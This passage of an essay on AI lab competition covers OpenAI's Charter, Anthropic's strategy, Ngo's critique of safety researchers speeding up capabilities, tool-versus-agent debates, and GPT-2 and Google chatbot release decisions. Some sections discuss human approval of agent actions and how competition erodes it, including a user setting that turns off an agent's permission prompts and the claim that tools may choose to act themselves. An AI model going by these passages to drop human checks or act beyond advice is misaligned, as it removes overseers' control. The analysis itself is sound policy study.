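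OpenAI became secretive, and by 2023 it was releasing almost no technical detail about its best model, so Alexander's worst case was never tested there. His essay was mainly about openness, but OpenAI had also added competition by existing, and becoming less open did not reduce that competition.

Some people who worried about AI supported OpenAI anyway. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017 in return for a seat on the board. OpenAI's backers had promised $1 billion, but donors gave only about $133 million in all, so more than a fifth of the charitable money came from a funder whose purpose was to make AI safer.

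### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could keep what he called the moral high ground by saying openly that it would not destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The OpenAI Charter, published that April, turned this into a promise. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

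The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

OpenAI's commitment to help a careful rival rather than compete with it was a serious attempt to deal with competition, and it fits the theory well. A team that would rather help a careful rival than beat it has no enmity towards it, and Armstrong and colleagues had suggested merging teams for the same reason. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the other project shares its values, is careful enough, is likely to succeed, and is ahead, so a company that distrusts its rivals or thinks it is winning never has to act.

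The clause also gives no guidance for a close race. If three companies each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, all three meet the numerical condition, but nobody can say which got close "before" the others. When everyone can see how close the competitors are, the 2013 model predicts the least safety in close races.

Critics were still holding OpenAI to the 2018 wording of its Charter in the summer of 2026, though OpenAI has never publicly invoked it. By August, according to Axios, Google's AI leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach, which is the kind of situation the Charter was written for. OpenAI could answer that it was not behind, or that Google was not careful enough, and no outsider can overrule it.

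### Anthropic and the case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's plan in 2013, joined OpenAI in 2016 and led much of its research. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Anthropic set out its reasoning in March 2023, in a statement called *Core Views on AI Safety*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive soon, and others will build it whatever Anthropic does.
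2. Some dangers appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another's work, need capable models to try them on.
3. A laboratory that wants to do this research therefore has to have models at or near the frontier.
4. Such models are expensive, so the laboratory needs investors and customers.
5. A successful company that is also careful can influence laws and lead competitors to copy its precautions. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

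The second step holds for some research but not all. Researchers have learned a good deal about how neural networks work from small ones, and outsiders can run many experiments on models that companies sell. The fourth step creates the pressure the plan is meant to resist, because investors and customers want better models quickly. As for the fifth, a careful company may raise standards, but its products may also push rivals to speed up.

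In 2022 Anthropic's rivals reacted to it before it had released a product to the public. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by that summer and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. Mallaby reports that OpenAI then hurried ChatGPT out in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. ChatGPT in turn pushed Google to release its own chatbot, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Anthropic did hold back, but its rivals could not see this and reacted to what they expected it to do. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem, in which stopping works only if the other firm can tell that you have stopped.

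In a 2023 statement, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's best model on many standard tests.

### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), he argued that researchers who said they were making AI safe did more than almost anyone to make it powerful. Their stated aim had been to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo calls this process, in which people produce the opposite of what they set out to do, "pessimization".

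The account of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI built in 2020, in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* centres on Amodei. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI needed a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, recalled struggling to get models to follow instructions and then deciding "let's just make the language models stronger". According to a passage by Hao that henryaj quotes, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted and other leaders backed him.

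Ngo's next piece of evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, Amodei, Irving and Jan Leike developed it for language models or worked on the projects leading up to that. They meant it as a step towards supervising machines that are better than people at a task. The method made chatbots pleasant to use, but Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came.

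Another route to ChatGPT was WebGPT, a 2021 system that let a language model look things up online. A member of its team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT's supporters at OpenAI presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can check facts should be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined the project. But a researcher who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI replied to Ngo that they had told the people involved at the time that this was a poor reason for the project.

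The same people then took the approach to other companies. DeepMind's leaders had been sceptical of language models and preferred to train agents in game-like worlds. According to Mallaby, Irving moved there from OpenAI and persuaded them that a race had begun without their noticing. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had expected the method to fail but later said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first research paper described a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that such assistants did not yet exist, so Anthropic was inventing a product in order to have something to align.

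Ngo withdrew one criticism, that Amodei had published OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Readers had told Ngo that OpenAI held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

### How much of this holds up

Safety-minded people clearly did this work, but their effect on the pace of AI is much less certain. Ngo says he can't reliably work out whether speeding AI up was bad for the world. He is more confident that the researchers' reasoning was self-serving, and that people who reason this way should not have great power.

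Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered less than Ngo thinks, because OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations to very similar effect. Ngo answers with OpenAI's 2022 comparison, in which people preferred a small model trained with feedback to one about a hundred times larger. As he reads the results, OpenAI had trained the larger model on good examples, but this didn't make up for the missing feedback. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluator, thinks the small model probably did well partly because it had learned the particular tastes of the people grading it. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

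Researchers also defended faster progress with the idea of an overhang. If easy improvements go unused for years, somebody may later use them all at once and AI will jump ahead. On this view, it is better to use them early, so that progress is slower when AI becomes dangerous. Ngo points out that people made this argument for whichever part of AI they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else, usually the supply of chips, would hold progress back later. But faster progress attracted money that paid for more chips, and AI investment made up 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

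One reader thought Ngo had missed the point of the argument, which concerns how many months pass between one dangerous level of AI and the next, not when the danger begins. If AI becomes dangerous in 2027, when the world has fewer chips than it would in 2032, it may advance more slowly from there. That is a coherent reason to hurry, but few of the people who used it estimated both how much sooner the danger would arrive and how much slower the later progress would be, as the argument requires.

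### Replies from inside the companies

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise very capable models, accepts that he would have made much the same choices as Christiano. He says he should change course if those choices made things worse, but he isn't convinced they did. He argues that almost any progress on alignment makes AI more useful and so brings in more money, so commercial benefits don't show that the work failed. He also thinks the present could easily have been worse. Current models mostly refrain from the damage they could do, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo replies that most of this was luck.

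Others defended the builders because building gave them influence. One reader argued that if everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of AI development, Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many university groups would have carried on. In the reader's view, people who dismissed the danger would then have run the companies, and campaigners for a pause would have had no warnings from chief executives to quote. This is a fair point about public debate, since Amodei and Hassabis have made it much easier to discuss catastrophe in a parliament than it was in 2013.

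Inside a company, such influence is harder to find. Marks himself calls influence from within a weak reason for safety-minded people to take jobs at AI companies, though he has found Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments. He expects employees to lose leverage as AI does more of the research, and thinks people who want to improve the world can very probably do better than speeding up their favourite developer. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, recalled that the company steered researchers away from discussing extinction in public, and that staff gained more socially by hinting at distrust of other laboratories than by proposing to coordinate with them. The company relaxed its rules on talking about risk only after months of internal pressure.

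A different defence is that nobody could have warned the world about AGI without attracting people who wanted to build it. Anyone told that a machine could transform civilisation can infer that it would be worth a fortune, as I. J. Good's readers could have done in 1965. Capabilities were also much easier to advance than alignment, so even a well-run movement might have made far more progress on capabilities. This defence excuses the people who gave warnings more than those who then founded companies, since Yudkowsky could tell Thiel about the danger without Altman having to start a second laboratory.

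### "Someone else will do it"

Every founder used some form of this argument, and its forecast was largely right. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT, and computing became cheaper every year. Hao believes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's gift for raising money, could have started the race to build giant models. Ngo is much harder on the safety researchers than most, but he thinks Hao is wrong, because cheaper hardware would eventually have made such models affordable to many others.

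To show that their entry did no harm, the founders also had to show that others would have built AGI about as soon, and no more carefully. The record from 2015 to 2022 gives little support to the claim about timing. DeepMind neglected language models until somebody arrived from OpenAI to argue for them, and as henryaj notes, it isn't obvious that anybody else was about to spend millions of dollars training one.

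It also matters who the "someone else" was.

| Decision | The rival in mind | Who was behind that rival |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's founding, 2015** | DeepMind, inside Google | Founders who had made safety a condition of their sale |
| **DeepMind's first large language model, 2020** | OpenAI | A research effort that safety-minded people had pushed to grow |
| **Anthropic's founding, 2021** | OpenAI and Google | The company its own founders had helped to put ahead, and DeepMind |
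| **ChatGPT's hurried release, 2022** | Anthropic | Former colleagues who were holding their chatbot back |

In each case, the decision-makers treated their rivals' behaviour as fixed, while those rivals were making similar decisions about them. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination within one community.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could together bring AGI forward by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose AGI would arrive three months later if any one of them had never existed, because the other two would do most of its work, but three years later if none of them had. Each founder could truthfully say that staying out would have delayed AGI by only three months. Those estimates add up to nine months, which leaves 27 of the 36 months unaccounted for. The figures are invented, but any group whose members can replace each other will have this problem.

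The founders were in a better position to solve the problem of competition than governments are. There were only a few dozen of them, they knew one another, and several had invested in each other's companies or worked in the same building. They could have agreed to limit the size of training runs or to release chatbots together. Their emails suggest why they didn't. In 2015 and 2016, Musk and Altman were much more worried about Hassabis winning than about how a second competitor would affect him.

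Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable anyway. *Book review* doubts this, and points out that the book's own evidence traces the race to Musk and Altman, for reasons that had nothing to do with China. Musk had lost a bidding war for DeepMind and quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page about whether it mattered if machines replaced people. A forecaster in 2014 could not have known that this would produce a rival laboratory within two years. But Hassabis had just turned down two billionaires who wanted to own the technology, and the forecaster could reasonably have expected at least one of them to try again.

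## Proposals to build AI that answers questions but does not act

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped to make AI safer by changing who built it. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted developers to build a different kind of machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. One of his main objections was that the Institute expected a superintelligent machine to act in the world, and so had to give it exactly the right goals. He thought a machine that only gave advice would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

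Karnofsky called this "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. In his terms, a tool works out which action would best serve some aim, given a fixed set of data, and shows people the result, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always leave out the step of acting, because almost all existing software already ran as a tool or could do so.

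With a tool, people would see a plan before anyone acted on it. The tool would have no aims of its own and so no reason to deceive them. Before building an agent, they could also use the tool to predict what an agent with the proposed goal would do. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if the Institute instead switched on an agent whose goals a hundred experts had checked.

A similar proposal is the "oracle", an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Karnofsky objected that such discussions usually pictured a machine with its own goals, locked in a box, whereas a tool would have no goals and need no box. That difference may not last because, according to *Tools want to become agents*,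 when someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan, that plan may be for the tool to do the work itself.

### Tallinn's warning

A year before the critique, Karnofsky had argued about the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. In their published emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn objected that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that asked for the best next action, carried it out and asked again. He also argued that if several groups had such tools, they would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time their machines spent waiting for people.

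Karnofsky agreed that the competitive pressure Tallinn described was real but did not think it very relevant. He expected the first reckless owner of a tool as capable as AGI to use it to design superweapons and take control, leaving no time for a long contest. Yet in his 2012 critique he considered a sudden jump to AGI unlikely. If AI improves gradually, many groups will have nearly equal tools for years, and competitive pressure matters most during that period.

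Karnofsky's critique did discuss a "race for power". He argued that a programmer who released an agent to beat other teams would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to stop and apply the Institute's theories. He proposed security measures to prevent anyone from launching such a machine. His reasoning is a good argument against the Institute's work, but it does not show how a developer that sold only tools would survive. He also pictured a greedy individual, but the developers most likely to remove the approval step were ordinary companies adding a feature that customers wanted.

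There was some evidence of this at the time. Karnofsky told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Seven months earlier, Google had announced that its experimental cars had covered 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

### Why agents might win

The independent writer Gwern Branwen developed the competitive objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are worth more to their users and learn better.

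The economic argument begins with the delay that a person adds. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the slowest remaining step limits the gain. If a person takes up half the time that a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players once contributed a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

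A system that can choose which examples to study needs fewer of them to learn. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It will need about a thousand examples if they are at random points, but only ten if it can pick the points itself and halve the remaining stretch each time. Gwern finds similar gains when systems choose how long to work on a problem, which part of an image to examine, or how to design their own successors. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

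Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares only performance, leaving out any harm the agent does. Vinge had already predicted that competition would favour more dangerous designs. If Gwern is right, the safety tax on a tool is unusually heavy, because the developer gives up both the value of the AI's actions and some of the AI's intelligence.

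The learning argument proves less than the economic one because it defines "action" very broadly. In Gwern's sense, a program acts when it chooses which part of a photograph to look at, even if it can't do anything in the outside world, such as send an email. AlphaGo had to play millions of games to become superhuman, but a player could still use it only as an adviser. Developers may therefore have to let systems act during training, but they can still choose to sell systems that only give advice.

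### Two firms and an approval button

Suppose two firms sell the same AI for office work. A typical task has 100 steps, each of which takes the AI 6 seconds, and computing costs $5 per task. The cautious firm pays a person $60 an hour to approve every step, which adds 54 seconds per step, while its rival requires no approvals. A firm could also require approval only at the five steps where a mistake would be expensive.

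| | Every step approved | Five steps approved | No approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per task** | 100 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Time with an AI ten times faster** | 91 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Cost per task** | $95 | $9.50 | $5 |

The cautious firm starts out ten times slower than its rival, although both have the same AI technology. When that AI becomes ten times faster, the cautious firm is 91 times slower than its rival.

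Approval still has some value if it prevents mistakes. If the unsupervised AI ruins one task in 20 and each failure costs the customer $1,000, failures add an average of $50 per task, which brings the careless firm's cost to $55. This is still well below the $95 cost with approval, even if the approver catches every mistake. Approving every step saves the customer money only if the AI would otherwise ruin more than 9 percent of tasks, or 0.9 percent if each failure costs $10,000. As the AI becomes more reliable, fewer customers will pay for full approval, and they have little reason to count damage to anyone else.

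The middle course, in which people approve only a few dangerous actions, does much better. If the five checks catch all the serious mistakes, they are worthwhile when the AI would otherwise ruin more than about one task in 220. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on a rule that people must approve everything than on this one.

### From ChatGPT to agents

ChatGPT, released in 2022, was close to Karnofsky's tool because it produced text and people decided what to do with it. Its success also counted against Gwern's claim about learning, since the models behind it had gained most of their ability by predicting human-written text. DeepMind, which had focused on agents instead, had to catch up. Gwern grants that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

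But within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. In March 2023 a games developer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, which prompted OpenAI's newer model GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal, carried it out, fed the result back to the model and repeated the process. Auto-GPT was almost exactly the master program that Tallinn had described twelve years earlier, but it often got stuck because the model was not yet good enough.

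Developers then trained their models for this kind of work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, and other companies adopted the method. In October 2024 Anthropic offered a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. As of late 2026, every leading developer sells agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

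Gwern's forecast about the market was therefore right. His forecast about learning also came true, but later and more narrowly than he expected. The best systems still get much of their knowledge from passive prediction, and reinforcement learning makes them better at using it.

### How much of this was competition?

Agents would be attractive even to a developer with no rivals. In the example of the two firms, a monopolist could drop the approver, save $90 per task and keep much of the money. Anti-lock brakes act without asking the driver's permission, for reasons that don't depend on competition between car makers. YouTube already dominated online video when its engineers replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The lead engineer called it the site's largest single launch improvement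 in two years, according to Gwern.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also say that laboratories work on agents because it makes business sense and users want them. They add that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developer intends this.

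Competition better explains why no leading developer refused to sell agents. A monopolist that feared agents could refuse to sell them and lose only the extra income, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. A developer with close rivals would lose the customers as well. Competition may also have affected the timing. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all showed agents that could operate a web browser. They may have been hurrying to match one another, or their models may have become good enough at about the same time. A monopolist would probably have sold agents eventually, but it could have taken longer and kept more of the approval steps.

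### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought competition would not force people to hand over control to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could do anything a single superintelligent agent could. Some services would be agents, but they would have limited jobs and stop when these were done.

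Drexler calls the argument that competition will make people give up strategic control "surprisingly weak". A government rarely has to choose its aims in a fraction of a second, even though a missile defence system may have to react faster than any person can. It could let AI handle the fast decisions, ask other AI systems for several excellent plans, and take its time choosing between them. In the example of the two firms, Drexler would keep people at the few steps that matter most, where waiting for their approval puts a firm at the least disadvantage.

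His prediction about the technology was partly wrong. He expected many specialised systems, but developers built general models that can translate, write code and give medical advice. He has since accepted that this brings general agents closer than he had thought. But the way companies sell AI fits his description quite well. A customer typically asks an agent to fix a fault or write a report, and the agent stops when it has finished.

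However, Drexler's account does not limit the size of these tasks. A job that takes a year and involves hiring people is still bounded. Drexler also wrote that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he considered agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem.

### An AI that only explains

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and a dozen co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would produce theories to explain observations. Another would use these theories to estimate how likely a given answer is to be true, and would report its uncertainty when the theories conflict. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million in donations to build it.

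Bengio's system does not have to replace agents, so he has an answer to the competitive objection that Karnofsky did not have. The system could work alongside agents, estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. If each check took half a second, the checks would add 50 seconds to the ten-minute task in the example, while human approval of every step adds 90 minutes. Customers and regulators could tolerate a delay that small.

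But the guard would have to understand what the agent was doing, and Gwern's argument about learning applies here too. An agent can learn by running its own experiments, but a system that never acts has to wait for people or other machines to supply results. If the guard falls far behind the agents it is checking, it will miss the most dangerous plans. Keeping up could require computing that costs far more than $30 million.

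### What would let such a plan survive

Some customers want limits. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it changes files or runs commands. But users can turn this off with a setting whose name includes "dangerously", which suggests that voluntary limits can easily disappear. Limits last better where every seller faces the same rules. In American hospitals, most AI programs that read medical scans flag a possible problem and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Licensing and the risk of lawsuits are part of the reason, and they prevent a competitor from winning the market simply by removing the doctor.

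Steven Byrnes once argued in a post that the need for a common rule favoured oracles. He reasoned that however safe a design is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so developers will eventually have to agree on where to stop. He thought inspectors could more easily check a rule that AGI may only display its output on a screen than a rule that allowed some independence. He also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would take real technical work. A reader replied that companies would insist each new feature was still allowed, and that people who always follow a machine's advice are not really in control of it. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

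Auto-GPT has since shown that turning a language model that answers questions into one that acts takes little work. Inspectors enforcing a rule against AI that acts would therefore have to check what people connect to a model, as well as what its developer sells. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for this and cut off customers who break the rule, but it cannot do so once people have downloaded the model. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so the rule would also have to cover the release of models, in both China and the United States.

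## Models held back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a new language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from almost any opening. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but not the training code or data.

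The reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) all concerned misuse by people, such as fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI expected others to copy the model. In the same announcement, it wrote that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do this at first, to give the field more time to discuss the problem, and promised to return to the subject in six months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admit that they had been unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

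In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse in between.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million | 8% |
| **May** | 355 million | 23% |
| **August** | 774 million | 50% |
| **November** | 1,558 million | 100% |

### Two students and $50,000

At first, other developers also held back their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size copy. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind after talking to other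 researchers.

This is more cooperation than Vinge or Moravec would have predicted, but it required little sacrifice. Hardly anyone was selling language models in 2019, so a group that kept one private lost some attention but no customers.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, within days of OpenAI's half-size release. They had no experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a programme for researchers. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had recommended, and got results close to OpenAI's on most of their tests. They argued that a great many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were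 the best tools for spotting machine-written text.

The two sides barely communicated. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, while Solaiman and colleagues complain that they could seldom find out how far anyone's replication had got. The students also published their dataset, although OpenAI had withheld its own. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

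OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. Others had already released larger models, so for about the last two months OpenAI was withholding something anyone could get elsewhere. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### What the nine months bought

OpenAI spent part of the delay watching online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mainly after the first press coverage, but no direct misuse and no sign that the people discussing it had the skill to do it. They could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

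OpenAI's outside partners tested what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on the writings of four extremist ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of news stories written by the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for those written by the half-size model. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

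OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1 percent of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be written by people.

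These findings are useful, and some required access to the full model before its public release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that independent auditors examine models during a staged release. It also suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over unflattering results. But there is little evidence that the delay prevented harm, because few people seem to have wanted to misuse GPT-2 even after its release.

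Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, criticized the decision more harshly than many outsiders did. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly years later and with far better systems. He suspects that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible for the Brown students, who subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", but less so for Nvidia, which trained a version more than five times as large that summer and had a commercial motive because it sold chips.

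Clark also estimates, using deliberately high figures, that training such a model cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. With costs falling that fast, no single developer could have kept a model like GPT-2 out of circulation for long. OpenAI had asked only for time, so its plan did not require this. Its mistake was thinking the danger was much closer than it was.

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

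The precedent was weak for models that people can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before releasing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead, and it never released the model for download. This precaution has lasted, probably because it also earns money.

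### The chatbots Google kept

Google held its chatbots back for longer than OpenAI held back GPT-2, and lost more by doing so. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began a chatbot as a side project. Google described it in a 2020 paper under the name Meena. The team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, recalls in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that the leaders said it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

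Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined De Freitas, and they developed Meena into LaMDA with more data and computing power. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google tried LaMDA in its voice assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, but would not offer a public demonstration. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year, although Pichai personally asked them to stay. They founded Character, which released chatbots in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

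Google came close to releasing LaMDA more than once. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, told reporters that the company had considered a release in May 2022 but dropped it when his claims caused controversy. In August 2022 Google let some users try a restricted version. Kelly reported in ITPro that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, later claimed Google had nearly launched before OpenAI did.

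### Safety, reputation or advertising

Google's executives gave safety as their reason, by which they meant the risk of false, biased and offensive answers. None of the reported discussions concerned AI escaping human control. At a federal antitrust trial in October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that it had not yet been responsible to release the technology to users. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the Justice Department argued Google had held back to protect its search monopoly. Both sides had a motive for their accounts, since the government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers and Google needed an innocent explanation for the delay.

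The evidence from before the trial is better. By 2020, when no rival chatbot threatened search, Google's leaders had objected to Meena on grounds of safety and fairness. Concern about reputation is just as well documented. Entrepreneur reported that when employees asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Meta had run into that risk in November 2022, when it withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after releasing it because scientists ridiculed its invented facts.

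The evidence that Google held back its chatbots to protect revenue is more indirect. That December, Grant and Metz pointed out in The New York Times that advertising brought in over 80 percent of Google's revenue, and that people who get a complete answer have less reason to click on an ad. Current and former employees told reporters that executives worried about the effect on advertising, but no published document shows an executive rejecting a release for that reason.

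Safety and reputation are hard to separate in Google's case because a chatbot that insults users or invents facts harms both the users and the company. This overlap made Google careful about visible faults. It also made that caution fragile, because how much a faulty chatbot would hurt Google's reputation depended on what other companies had released.

### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had grown partly out of its alignment research, on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who had seen a memo and heard a recording of a meeting, reported that Pichai had disrupted the work of many groups. Google reassigned teams to help develop and release new AI products before its conference in May. The teams came from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments, and included people whose job had been to find problems with products.

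In January 2023 The New York Times described slides in which Google planned more than 20 new products and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. According to Quartz, the team's manager, Sissie Hsiao, later described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

Google announced the result, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft was due to present a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Bard's first advertisement named the wrong telescope as the first to photograph a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT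 Competitor Bard*.

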